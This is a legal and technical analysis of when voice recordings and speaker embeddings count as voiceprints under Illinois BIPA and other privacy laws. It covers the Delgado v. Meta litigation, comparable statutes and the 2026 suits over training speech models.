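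The parties also disagreed about mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compressed version of the mel spectrum that the assistant computed from each customer's speech. Experts on both sides called them a mathematical representation of the information in the sound. McDonald's argued that this did not make them voiceprints, and that the assistant did not keep them after the conversation. The second argument matters more under a capability test, because older speaker recognition systems took these coefficients as input, so somebody who kept them could have tried to recognise the customer later.

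Carpenter also used the McDonald's mobile app and may have redeemed offers through it on the days in question. An app record can link a customer's name to an order, and therefore to the customer's voice. McDonald's replied that combining the assistant's data with other records would not show that the company had collected a voiceprint. Meta later faced the same problem on a much larger scale.

### Zellmer and the faces of strangers

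The most influential ruling on whether data must be capable of identifying a person concerns faces. Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software computed a string of numbers, called a "face signature", from each face it detected. It then compared the signature with stored templates of users who had face recognition switched on. Zellmer had no template, so the software could not match him.

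In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled for Meta because it found no real dispute that the face signatures could not identify anyone. Facebook discarded them almost at once, and nobody could reconstruct a face from the numbers. The signatures were therefore neither biometric identifiers nor biometric information. But the court endorsed an earlier Illinois ruling that BIPA applies to face scans that a company could use to identify people, even if it does not.

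The court in *Zellmer* therefore rejected both the measurement test and the use test. Facebook had measured Zellmer's face, but that was not enough. Because those measurements already existed, the court did not have to decide whether an unprocessed photograph or recording counts when a company could measure it later.

A stored speaker embedding would be harder to defend than Facebook's face signatures, because a company can match it to the speaker's other recordings and a synthesiser can use it to imitate her voice. An embedding that the company deletes within a second is more like those signatures, especially if the company has no other recordings of that person.

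### How Delgado's case began

Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, sued Meta in federal court in California in August 2023. She had dictated messages on Facebook or its Messenger app, sent recordings of her voice and made audio calls. She claimed that Meta had made a voiceprint of her without the required notice, release or retention policy. She sought to represent everyone in Illinois whose voice data Meta had collected.

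Meta first argued that California law applied because its terms of service said so, but Illston disagreed. Applying California law would have removed the protection Illinois gives its residents, since California's consumer privacy act does not cover them and lets individuals sue only over security breaches. The choice of law could decide such a case. In September 2026, Meta defeated a separate voiceprint claim under California law, according to *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026).

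Meta's second argument was that Delgado had described only the recording of her voice. She relied on two documents to show more than recording. One was a patent on identifying users of a social network by voiceprint, which Facebook had applied for in 2016 and received in 2020. The other was a privacy notice from January 2023, in which Meta told US users that it might collect recordings of their voices and that certain features might use the recordings to identify them.

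In one example from the patent, Jan is watching television at Marsha's house. Marsha's device identifies Jan from her voiceprint and her connection to Marsha on the network, then chooses content and advertisements for both women. The connection makes recognition much easier by narrowing the search. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, comparing Jan with three billion users would produce about three million false matches, while comparing her with Marsha's 300 friends would produce an average of 0.3.

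Meta replied that owning a patent shows only a right to stop others from using an invention, and that it had written the privacy notice to comply with California law. Both points could matter at trial, but on a motion to dismiss the judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and decide only whether they make a plausible claim. In February 2024 Illston found that they did. She noted that the notice addressed people throughout the United States, and she held that recordings that may be used to identify someone are more than "mere" recordings.

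She also rejected the use test. Following several Illinois rulings, she defined a voiceprint as data unique to an individual that *could* be used to identify someone, so Delgado did not have to allege that Meta had identified her. The ability to identify her was the decisive part of the definition, rather than the word "unique".

Judges in those Illinois rulings described the capability to identify someone in two ways. In the 2022 McDonald's ruling, the judge asked whether the *voiceprint* could identify someone. In a case against the pharmacy chain CVS, another judge asked whether collecting the data made the *company* capable of determining people's identities. The second test also depends on what else the company knows. A face scan with no name attached might pass the first test, if it could be used to recognize the person again, but fail the second.

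Illston dismissed two of Delgado's claims. The first was that Meta had profited from her biometric data by using it to improve its products and advertising. Illston held that such a claim requires a company to give others access to the data, or to a product that incorporates it, in return for something of value. The second claim concerned security. Delgado had pointed out that Meta was a frequent target of cyberattacks, but this did not show how it stored voice data. Delgado chose not to amend these claims, so the case continued on the retention policy and on notice and consent.

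### What Meta had to disclose

By January 2025, Delgado and Meta were arguing about which evidence Meta had to hand over. Meta wanted to answer only for technology it had "set up" to analyse the voices of Facebook and Messenger users in Illinois. Delgado wanted to know what Meta could do as well as what it had done.

Meta argued that Delgado was asking whether it had technology that could create other data from its recordings, and whether that other data could identify someone, rather than whether the recordings themselves could. According to Meta, this question fell wholly outside BIPA. The distinction became central to the case.

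Illston ordered Meta to give fuller answers and did not limit them to technology already in use on Illinois users. Both sides relied on *Zellmer*, but the Ninth Circuit had decided that case after examining in detail how Meta made, used and stored face signatures. Delgado was entitled to gather the same sort of evidence about voices. Illston left the deeper legal argument for summary judgment and did not decide whether Meta's answers also had to cover recordings from its other products.

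### The 2026 rulings

Meta then asked for summary judgment. At a hearing on 15 May 2026, Illston said she was inclined to refuse because there was enough evidence of a factual dispute (Atkins, 2026, *Meta Fights Uphill To Nix BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). She refused later that month, in a decision that was sealed until June.

Meta argued that BIPA does not apply to "mere voice recordings" and that it had never used Delgado's recordings to identify her. According to Barnes & Thornburg, Illston replied that whether Meta had done so was not the question, because "BIPA applies if it could." Delgado had presented evidence of systems that link recordings to accounts and calculate probable matches. Kaamel reports that this evidence included expert opinions and Meta's internal records. *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes the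 dispute as being about whether Meta's voice-processing systems and account data together could identify users by their voices.

Meta also argued that a voiceprint requires enrolment, in which a user deliberately provides a voice sample to go with her name. Illston rejected this, holding that other means of identification are enough. Her answer makes technical sense, because someone who sends 50 voice messages from her own account has given the company 50 samples with her name on them. Software could average the samples' embeddings and compare the result with a voice in somebody else's recording. Research on meeting software has shown that even an invitation list can supply the names of unidentified speakers.

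An account name by itself proves much less. If Delgado sends a message from her account, Meta knows who probably sent it without measuring her voice. Barnes & Thornburg warns employers that linking recordings to account information or employee records may be enough to bring them under BIPA. That is sensible advice for a cautious employer, but it reads the Act too broadly unless the voice itself helps identify the speaker, since otherwise any voicemail labeled with the caller's name would be a voiceprint.

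In refusing summary judgment, Illston decided only that a reasonable jury could side with Delgado on the evidence. She did not find that Meta had made a voiceprint, and she expressly declined to "precisely delineate" when a recording becomes one. A jury could still conclude that Meta's systems could not recognise Delgado, or that nobody had ever connected the relevant parts.

In June Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately instead of waiting for the case to end. It wanted the Ninth Circuit to decide whether a recording alone is a voiceprint simply because a company has the technical ability to convert it into a different kind of data that, combined with other data, could identify the speaker (MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026)). Illston refused in July, saying that Meta "strains to frame its question" as purely legal when *Zellmer* had already provided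 the controlling standard (MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026)).

Meta's question seems more open than that answer suggests. *Zellmer* settles that capability matters, but it concerned numbers that Facebook had already computed, so it does not settle whether a judge should also count numbers that a company could compute but has not. Delgado may never need that answer, because her case will fit *Zellmer* if she proves that Meta's systems already extracted features from her voice that could identify her. Delgado's case was still under way in September 2026.

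### Meeting tools and customer calls

Other plaintiffs have accused Fireflies, Microsoft Teams and Zoom of making voiceprints of people in online meetings without the consent BIPA requires. Whether the allegations hold depends largely on how each product works. A tool that only produces a transcript may measure voices no more closely than the McDonald's assistant did. One that also performs diarisation usually computes embeddings, which could be used to match a speaker from one meeting to the next.

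Under the use test, the Act would not cover a tool that adds no names. Under the capability test, the tool's maker would have to show that the embeddings could not identify anyone, perhaps because the tool deletes them after each meeting and keeps no names. That would be hard if the tool also has the invitation list and stores the audio.

Consent is difficult to get in meetings because the host may have accepted the provider's terms, but the guests may never have seen them. The Act requires a release from the person whose voiceprint the company collects, so the host's agreement does not cover everyone else. A provider could ask each participant to sign a release electronically on joining, or leave speaker labelling off until everyone has signed.

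*Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a proposed class action makes a similar claim against Walmart, accusing it of creating voiceprints from customers' phone calls without the required consent. The claim would be weak if Walmart merely recorded calls to check the quality of service, but much stronger if it used software to compare callers with known fraudsters.

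According to Yelovets in *When a voice becomes data*, Illinois voice professionals filed nine suits in May 2026 over the use of public recordings to develop AI systems.

### Who has the voiceprint

A company is liable for a voiceprint only if it possesses or obtains it. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, upheld the dismissal of a suit by users of Samsung phones and tablets because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung has their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*.

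The Samsung suit concerned face templates that the company's photo software made on users' devices. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeal court had taken a similar view of face and fingerprint data that users stored on their own iPhones and could delete. A company therefore does not possess a template merely because it wrote the software that makes it.

The same reasoning should protect some voice products. If a phone computes and stores its owner's voiceprint without ever sending it to the manufacturer, the manufacturer can argue that it has nothing to disclose or destroy. A meeting service that computes embeddings on its own servers cannot make that argument. The Samsung ruling would not help Meta much, because Meta receives and stores users' messages. It would help only if the features that could identify Delgado existed solely on her phone.

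Possession also limits the capability test. The Samsung users lost because they did not plausibly allege that the company had their data, even though its software had produced the templates. A company that holds a recording but has never computed a voiceprint from it does have the speaker's data. Still, it would be odd for that company to be in a worse position than one whose software had computed a voiceprint on somebody's phone, so the argument comes back to whether a recording is enough to count as a voiceprint.

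### Whether every large audio archive contains voiceprints

Whether a company's voice data counts as a voiceprint depends on how broadly a court reads Illinois law. On a broad reading, it is enough that the company has recordings it could turn into voiceprints, while a narrow reading requires the company to already have measurements that could identify the speaker.

The broad reading would make almost every large collection of named recordings a collection of voiceprints. Speaker recognition models such as ECAPA-TDNN are free to download, and anyone with modest technical skills can run one. Meta's size and patents would hardly matter, because a school with a year of voicemails and a parents' phone list has the same basic ability, as does a journalist who keeps interviews on a laptop. Yet in *Rivera v. Google* (2017), the Illinois ruling that McDonald's relied on, the judge said that a journalist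 who records a voice without generating a voiceprint does not violate the Act.

The broad reading also creates a timing problem. A company must get a release before it obtains a voiceprint, so it must be able to tell in advance whether it will obtain one. If capability includes software that the company might acquire later, a recording that was not a voiceprint in 2015 could become one in 2026 even if the recording itself never changed. The use test fails for a similar reason, because it makes the duty to give notice depend on what happens afterwards.

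There is a serious argument for the broad reading. The Illinois legislature worried that people cannot replace stolen biometric data, and a thief with clear recordings can compute the voiceprints himself. BIPA, as written, leaves this real danger mostly to other laws. The narrow reading would also let a company avoid the Act by keeping the audio and not computing voiceprints until it wanted to identify someone. But the company would then need a release before computing anything, so the narrow reading delays the duty without removing it.

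The narrow reading is better because it fits the word "voiceprint", the facts of *Zellmer* and the requirement of prior consent. It resembles the ICO's view that a recording becomes biometric data only after specific technical processing, but its consequences are harsher. In Illinois, a company needs a written release for an embedding that could identify the speaker, whatever its purpose, while in Europe an embedding that nobody uses to recognise people can stay outside the strictest rules.

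Even under the narrow reading, courts still have to decide how reliably the data must identify people. BIPA sets no maximum error rate, and the same embedding might identify Jan among Marsha's friends but not among all Facebook users. Courts could sensibly judge the data in the setting where the company could realistically use it, including any names or contacts the company holds. For Delgado, that would mean testing Meta's systems on recordings like hers and measuring how often they recognise the right person.

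## How other laws define voice biometrics

Illinois law protects voiceprints but leaves it to judges to define them. Texas law is similar. Other legislatures partly specified what counts as biometric data, but their laws conflict. Virginia excludes audio recordings and data generated from them, while California includes some unanalysed recordings. Washington State has taken both approaches, in laws passed six years apart.

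Suppose a shop stores 10,000 phone calls, each from a different adult customer and filed under that customer's account. Its software computes speaker embeddings to separate the customer's words from the employee's in the transcript, then deletes the embeddings the same day. Someone could use the embeddings to recognise a customer in another call, but the shop never does.

### Laws that list voiceprints

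Chapter 503 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* includes "voiceprint" in its list of protected biometric identifiers but doesn't define the word. A company must inform people and get their consent before it captures their voiceprints for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. The company must destroy the voiceprints within a year after that purpose ends.

Only the state can enforce the Texas law, which carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*. If each of the shop's callers counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, compared with $10 million for negligence in Illinois. Because Texans cannot sue for themselves, Texas judges get fewer chances to decide what a voiceprint is.

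The shop's position in Texas is therefore uncertain. Neither the list nor the consent rule mentions the purpose of identifying someone, so an embedding that could identify a caller may be a voiceprint even if the shop doesn't use it that way. The shop could argue, as McDonald's did in Illinois, that the ordinary meaning of "voiceprint" includes the purpose of identifying someone.

The state could also argue that every clear recording contains a voiceprint, based on the word "containing" in an amendment in force since January 2026. The amendment provides that people do not consent to the capture of their biometric identifiers just because media "containing" those identifiers is publicly available, unless they made the media available themselves. This argument is weak because the amendment concerns consent to capture, and the law still applies only when someone captures the identifier.

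Texas exempts "voiceprint data retained by a financial institution", so Anna's bank could keep her voiceprint there without following this law. The exception does not cover other biometrics, so a bank would need her consent to scan her face. *H.B. No. 1977* (Parker, 2021) proposed deleting the reference to voiceprints so that the exception would cover financial institutions as a whole, but the reference remains in the current law.

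The 2026 amendment also exempts some AI training, as well as AI systems deployed to prevent or detect fraud. A Texas shop could probably check every caller against a list of known fraudsters without asking for consent, but an Illinois shop would need a written release from each caller.

### Laws that exclude recordings and data made from them

The Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* (2017) covers data from automatic measurements of biological characteristics, such as a voiceprint, that "is used to identify a specific individual". It excludes any "video or audio recording or data generated therefrom". The definition's wording is unchanged in Counsel Stack's *Washington Statutes* (2026).

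The two sentences are hard to reconcile, because software usually computes a voiceprint from recorded sound. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Law* (2017) that the exclusion might remove speaker recognition data from the law, depending on how courts interpret it. The word "voiceprint" would then have almost no effect, a result courts try to avoid.

A court could give the word "voiceprint" some effect by limiting the exclusion to voiceprints that software computes from a saved file, so that those computed from live sound remain protected. But a company could then avoid the law by saving the audio first, even though it would then hold more information about the speaker. A court could instead hold that the exclusion stops applying once a company uses the data to identify someone. This makes more sense, but Washington's legislators did not write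 that condition into the law. Connecticut's 2022 privacy act includes such a condition, excluding data generated from a recording "unless such data is generated to identify a specific individual".

Even if Washington's 2017 act covers voiceprints, it restricts very little of what companies do with them. The main duty applies to companies that "enroll" someone for a "commercial purpose". Enrolling means storing a template in a database that matches it to a specific person. A commercial purpose means selling or disclosing the identifier to others so that they can market unrelated goods or services. A shop that used voiceprints only to check callers' identities would not have a commercial purpose. The act also excludes security purposes and banks, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

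Virginia's *Consumer Data Protection Act* uses the 2017 definition almost word for word, including the exclusion, and Iowa's act has the same exclusion. Many states with general privacy acts now define biometric data, and BCLP's *Washington My Health Data Act FAQs* lists Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, Iowa and Montana among them. A company therefore has to check whether each state's exclusion has an exception like Connecticut's.

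Virginia adds a second limit, which resembles Article 9 of the GDPR. Biometric data is sensitive only when a company processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". The shop's embeddings do not meet the definition of biometric data, and they would not be sensitive even if they did. The embeddings and recordings are still personal data if the shop can reasonably link them to a customer, so customers can ask to see or delete them. The act does not protect the employee's side of the call, because it excludes people acting in an employment context.

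### Laws that include recordings a voiceprint could come from

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) counts voice recordings as biometric information if "an identifier template", such as a voiceprint, can be extracted from them. On its own, this wording would cover nearly every clear recording of speech, even if nobody has analysed it.

A 2024 bill, in the version that Vote Smart reproduces, narrowed the start of the definition of biometric information to bodily or behavioural characteristics that a company uses or intends to use to establish someone's identity. An earlier version, which LegiScan reproduces, covered characteristics that "can be used" for this, whether or not the company used them that way or intended to.

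A recording should therefore qualify only if a template can be extracted from it *and* the company uses the voice, or intends to use it, to establish identity. The other reading, that recordings qualify automatically because the statute lists them, would make the change from "can be used" almost pointless for voices. The shop's calls are probably not biometric information in California, but they are still personal information, and customers have rights over them.

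California's rules on risk assessments use a wider concept. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define "physical or biological identification or profiling" to include analysing "vocal intonation" to infer emotion. Like the EU's AI Act, the definition covers measurements too crude to recognise anyone, provided the company can reasonably link them to a particular person. Software that rates how angry a shop's customers sound could therefore be covered even if the shop already knows who they are.

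The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) includes voice recordings "from which an identifier template can be extracted" in its definition of biometric data, even if no one uses them to establish identity. The data must identify a consumer, but it can do so "in combination with other data", such as an account number in a shop's files. *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act*, by the law firm Quarles, describes this definition as generally broader than the 2017 definition.

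The act defines health status to include biometric data, so a recording of someone ordering a lamp may count as "consumer health data" even if she never mentions her health. This definition also makes it harder for the shop to argue that the data must reveal something about her health.

If the act applies, the shop needs each customer's consent to keep the calls, unless it needs the calls to provide what the customer asked for. Recording an order might fall under that exception, but keeping the call for a year to train staff probably would not. The act protects Washington residents and anyone whose data a company collects in the state. Because "collect" includes any processing, the act might protect a customer in Ohio whose call the shop analyses on a server in Washington. Like Virginia's act, it does not protect employees.

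### Federal rules that name voiceprints

The Federal Trade Commission's children's privacy rule applies to websites and apps that collect information from children under 13. In 2025 the commission extended the rule to biometric identifiers that "can be used for the automated or semi-automated recognition of an individual", including voiceprints. It had also proposed to cover any data derived from a child's voice, but dropped this after critics called it too broad. The final wording is a capability test because it depends on whether the data can be used to recognize someone, while the rejected wording would have come close to a measurement test.

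The rule already treated an audio file containing a child's voice as personal information, so it applies to a service that keeps recordings even if the service never computes voiceprints. The service generally needs a parent's consent for either. An exception lets a service collect audio without consent just to answer a child's request, if it deletes the file straight afterwards. A talking toy that stored embeddings to tell two sisters apart would not fit the exception, even if it never collected their names.

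The US Justice Department's rule on bulk data transfers, in force since April 2025, is meant to keep sensitive data about Americans from countries such as China and Russia. Its list of biometric identifiers includes "voice prints and patterns". The definition covers characteristics used to recognise people or verify their identity that "are enrolled in a biometric system", along with the templates the system creates. The rule applies to biometric data on more than 1,000 Americans, even if the data is encrypted or anonymised.

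The shop has ten times that many callers, but it has not enrolled any of them or used their voices to recognise them. If it introduced a voice login and hired a Chinese company to run it, the rule would restrict the contract. The rule defines voiceprints narrowly but covers them in a broad range of forms.

### Sensitivity in China and Canada

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 defines personal information as sensitive if leaking or misusing it could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property, and gives biometric information as an example. A 2024 guide from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists voiceprints as biometric information. A company can process sensitive information only if it has a specific purpose and sufficient necessity. If it relies on consent, it must get separate consent.

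Under this approach, the shop's embeddings are probably sensitive in China, because a thief could misuse them whatever the shop's reasons for computing them. Its recordings are a harder case because the guide names voiceprints but not recordings, even though a thief could do even more with recordings.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses does not define biometric information, so the privacy commissioner's guidance matters more. In August 2025, the commissioner published guidance that classifies biometric information as sensitive if it can uniquely identify someone. Companies generally need express consent to use sensitive information. The commissioner had already applied the consent requirement to voices in 2022, finding that a telecommunications company had not obtained appropriate consent for a voiceprint login. The shop's embeddings would probably be sensitive in Canada too, although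 a company that uses them only to label a transcript can argue that this poses less risk than a login.

### The shop's calls under each law

The table shows whether each law's special rules for biometric or sensitive data would apply to the shop. It assumes that the law covers the shop and its callers, except in the row on children.

| Law | Do the special rules apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
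| GDPR | Probably not, but unsettled | The shop doesn't use the embeddings to recognise anyone |
| Illinois (BIPA) | Probably | The embeddings could identify callers |
| Texas | Unclear | The law lists voiceprints without defining them |
| Washington, 2017 act | No | The shop neither identifies callers by voice nor sells their data for marketing |
| Virginia | No | The embeddings come from recordings and have another purpose |
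| California (CCPA) | Probably not | The shop doesn't use voices to establish identity, or intend to |
| Washington, health-data act | Probably | Someone could extract a template from the recordings |
| US children's privacy rule | No | The callers are adults using the phone |
| US bulk-data rule | No | The shop has not enrolled anyone or sent data abroad |
| China | Probably | Leaked embeddings could harm callers |
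| Canada | Probably | The embeddings could identify callers |

If the shop stopped computing embeddings and kept only the recordings, Washington's health-data act would probably be the only law in the table that still applied. Under the broad reading of BIPA, the Illinois law would also apply.

If the shop instead started using the embeddings to recognise returning customers, the GDPR's strictest rules and California's rules on biometric information would clearly apply. It would be much harder to dispute that Texas's law applied. Washington's 2017 act would still not apply as long as the shop did not sell or disclose the data for marketing. Virginia's law might apply, depending on whether its exclusion for data generated from recordings covers voiceprints.

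### The California suit against Meta

On 15 September 2026, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a suit against Meta by Nicholas Robinson, a California resident. According to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026), Robinson claimed that Meta had violated an anti-hacking law by collecting his voiceprint when he made a Messenger call. Breyer held that Robinson had consented to the alleged collection by accepting Meta's terms of service.

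Four months earlier, Judge Illston of the same court had refused to end Natalie Delgado's case about the same app. The rulings are compatible because the two laws treat consent differently. Anti-hacking laws prohibit taking data without permission, so Robinson's claim failed if he had given permission, whether or not Meta had made a voiceprint.

Delgado's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) relies on BIPA's consent rule, which a general agreement to let Meta use personal data does not satisfy. Terms that did not mention a voiceprint could not have given Delgado the written notice BIPA requires, even if she clicked to accept them.

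Delgado also still has to prove that there was a voiceprint. Robinson's suit failed on consent alone, so it offers little guidance on that question.

Robinson's choice of an anti-hacking law reflects how few options Californians have, since they can sue under the CCPA only over security breaches. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 637.3* lets people sue over "voice prints" for their actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater, but it covers only systems that examine a voice to test whether the speaker is telling the truth. Under this provision, an insurer would need callers' written consent in advance to screen them for signs of lying, but not to recognise them from the same recordings.

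Washington's health-data act would have prevented Meta from relying on its general terms, because accepting "a general or broad terms of use agreement" does not count as consent under the act. Meta could still argue that it needed to process a caller's voice to provide the call he requested, but it could hardly argue that it needed to make a voiceprint.

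## Whether training a speech model creates voiceprints

Whether training a model on people's recordings creates voiceprints depends on the training method. Some methods store an entry for every speaker, which is close to a voiceprint under any definition. Others never separate one speaker from another, although the model still learns much about voices. Journalists, narrators and musicians are suing companies in the United States over such training. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether this training creates voiceprints.

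### What happens to a recording in training

Suppose a developer's training data includes an hour-long podcast episode by Anna. The software repeatedly takes a clip, has the model predict something about it and measures the error. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the error grows as that weight increases, and the learning rate keeps each adjustment small. While processing the clip, the model also computes temporary values in every layer, which the software normally discards after the adjustment. Information about Anna's voice can therefore remain in the weights or in files the developer saves during training.

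A developer trains a speech recogniser by having it predict the transcript of a recording, such as Anna's clip. The error depends only on the words, so training rewards the model for treating her "car" and another speaker's "car" alike. Her voice still affects the temporary values the model computes from the clip. Li and colleagues could recognise speakers from the internal values of w2v-BERT 2.0, but that model had learned by predicting hidden stretches of speech, which depend partly on the voice. A model trained only on transcripts may retain less information about the voice. The finished speech recogniser produces text and can't speak in Anna's voice. It also can't recognise her unless somebody builds a speaker recogniser on top of it.

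Text-to-speech models with more than one voice need an input that specifies which voice to produce. In one design, the developer gives each speaker a row of numbers in a table. During training, the model generates a sentence using the row for one speaker, Anna, and training adjusts both the row and the model's weights to bring the output closer to her recording of that sentence. The row becomes a summary of how she sounds and stays in the finished model, which can then speak any sentence in her voice. Nobody can compare the row directly with a new recording, but anyone with the model can use the row to generate speech and compare that speech with other recordings.

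In another design, a separate network computes a speaker embedding from each clip. ZONOS3-Mini, for example, can generate speech from a 192-number embedding. The developer may discard the training speakers' embeddings or save them to avoid computing them again. The finished model works without Anna's embedding, but anyone with a clip of her and the same network can recompute it.

During training, the embedding network stores a reference direction for each speaker in the recordings it learns from. Someone could match a new recording against these directions, so the layer that contains them is in effect a collection of voiceprints. Engineers remove that layer when training ends, but it may survive in copies of the network that they saved earlier.

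A developer can train a model to clone voices from short samples by splitting each training recording in two. The model receives the first few seconds and a transcript of the rest, and has to predict how the rest sounds. To do this well, it must reproduce the speaker's voice from the first part, but it can represent that voice in temporary values, without a name or a stored entry for the speaker. The finished model can imitate a person when given a new sample of their voice, whether or not that person was in its training data. A good clone of someone's voice is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained on that person's recordings.

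Many large audio models first convert sound into tokens. A network describes each short slice of sound with a list of numbers, then replaces the list with the number of the closest entry in a fixed "codebook". Recording which of 1,024 entries was chosen takes 10 bits. A system that uses eight codebooks, each correcting the error left by the one before, and 75 slices a second produces 600 tokens, or 6,000 bits, a second. Uncompressed 16-bit sound at 16,000 samples a second takes 256,000 bits a second. A decoder can turn such tokens back into speech that sounds like Anna, so they are closer to a compressed recording than to a voiceprint. Other kinds of token mainly capture what someone said and lose much of the voice.

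The model then learns to predict the next token. Anna's next tokens are easier to predict if the model internally represents how she sounds, so training rewards it for doing so even if nobody designed it to.

| Type of training | Representation of each speaker | Kept after training? | Can the finished model reproduce the voice? | Can it recognise the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Temporary values that mix voice and words | No | No | Only with added layers |
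| Text-to-speech with a speaker table | A row of numbers | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Text-to-speech with computed embeddings | An embedding | If the developer saves it | Yes, from an embedding | The embedding network can |
| Cloning from a sample | Usually temporary values | Usually not | Yes, from a sample | Only with added layers |
| Predicting audio tokens | Temporary values | No, but the token files may be | Often, from a sample | Only with added layers |

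### The suits and their argument

Illinois voice professionals filed nine suits in May 2026 against Adobe, Alphabet and its subsidiary Google, Apple, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung, according to Common Dreams. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin, a Chicago broadcast journalist for five decades, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. Capitol News Illinois calls the suits a new frontier for the state's biometric privacy law, which until then had mostly produced settlements over employees' fingerprints.

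Musicians had begun suing earlier. Songwriters sued Uncharted Labs, the company behind the music generator Udio, in October 2025, according to Law360's *Woulard et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*. Others have sued Suno and Google. In ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*, the law professor Matthew Kugler says they use BIPA because it could let them avoid the fair use defence, which permits some copying without the owner's consent in copyright cases.

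In Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) against ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, the plaintiffs cite five duties in BIPA and argue that a breach of each supports a separate award. On that view, one person could claim $5,000 for negligence or $25,000 for reckless or intentional violations. If the training data included 10,000 Illinois speakers, the company could owe between $50 million and $250 million.

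The central argument in these suits has four premises:

1. The company trained its models on public recordings of the plaintiffs.
2. Training extracted features that can identify each speaker.
3. Extracting those features counts as collecting a voiceprint.
4. Publishing a recording is not consent to that collection.

If all four are true, the company needed a written release from each speaker, and the plaintiffs say that it never asked for one.

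### Did the companies use these recordings?

In June 2026 Google asked a federal court in Chicago to dismiss a musicians' suit over its music generator, Lyria. The musicians cannot see the training data, so they rely partly on inference. Google (2026) argues that their only basis for saying it used their songs is that the songs were on YouTube while it was developing Lyria.

In late July, Google and Meta also asked judges to dismiss the journalists' and narrators' suits (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). Google objected that the plaintiffs had not specified which recordings were in its training data, according to Kaamel. Meta argued that nothing supports the claim that it used their recordings (Shopifreaks, *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits*, 2026).

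This defence is strongest at the start of a case. Someone with decades of broadcasts online is more likely than an ordinary podcaster to be in a huge speech dataset, but a judge may want more than a probability. If the judge lets the case continue, the companies' lists of training files could show whether that person's recordings were included.

The plaintiffs suing ElevenLabs also cite an earlier suit against the company. In August 2024, two voice actors claimed that ElevenLabs had made its stock voices "Bella" and "Adam" by training on their audiobooks. The parties settled on confidential terms a year later. The settlement did not establish that the claim was true, or that ElevenLabs used anyone else's recordings.

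### Did training extract identifying features?

The musicians say that Google "could not have built" Lyria's singing voices without computing representations of human voices. Google replies that the musicians identify no step at which it isolated or stored any one person's voice. According to Google, the musicians say it removed the artists' names, turned the recordings into tokens, trained a model to predict the tokens, and then linked token patterns to general descriptions, such as a male voice singing emotionally.

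That is a good answer to the claim as the musicians make it. A token model can learn to sing without a table of singers or a separate speaker embedding. It probably represents each voice in the temporary values it computes, because that helps with prediction. But these resemble the face signatures in *Zellmer*, which Facebook discarded almost at once. To win a claim based on those values, the musicians would have to show that Google could have used them to recognise somebody.

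Google also cites *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), an earlier decision by Sunil Harjani, the judge in the musicians' case. The plaintiff in *Martell* argued that software must have scanned his face to compute a "hash", a code that represents a photo. Harjani dismissed the claim because computing a code for a whole photo doesn't necessarily involve measuring the faces in it. The musicians' inference is somewhat stronger, because a model that produces convincing singing must have learned something about voices. But it may have learned how voices vary in general without computing anything that would identify a particular plaintiff.

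Google also makes a weaker argument based on Magenta RealTime, a model it has released whose 800 million weights anyone can inspect. The musicians describe this model as a close relative of one of Google's Lyria models, and Google points out that they have found no voiceprints in its weights. Someone inspecting the weights might well find a table of speakers, but could not find embeddings that a developer computed during training and then deleted. Information about a voice would also be hard to spot if it were spread across many weights.

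The musicians rely on the privacy notice for ProducerAI, Google's music-making website, which says its models "may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording". Google answers that the notice covers recordings that ProducerAI's users upload, while the musicians' songs were on YouTube. The notice shows that Google thinks some of its music software may extract voiceprints, but not that Lyria's training did so.

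Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) against Meta notes that Meta does not offer its AI voice translation for Reels, its short videos, in Illinois or Texas. This suggests that Meta saw a legal risk in the feature, which imitates the voice in a user's video. But a model can imitate a voice without having kept a voiceprint of anyone in its training data.

Whether training creates voiceprints may depend on the product, though the suits often group products together. The journalists' suit against Google covers voice assistants, automatic dubbing and text-to-speech, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. The claim would be strong for any product whose developers trained a speaker-embedding network on the plaintiffs' recordings or gave each plaintiff a row in a speaker table. It would be weak for a speech recogniser trained only to produce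 transcripts.

### Does extraction count as collection?

Google argues that BIPA's consent rule applies only to a company that takes an active step to obtain a voiceprint, not to one that merely holds information that could become one. This narrow reading of BIPA is a sound defence for a company that only has recordings. It would not help a company that had computed speaker embeddings, since computing them is an active step. So if the plaintiffs prove extraction, they should usually be able to prove collection too.

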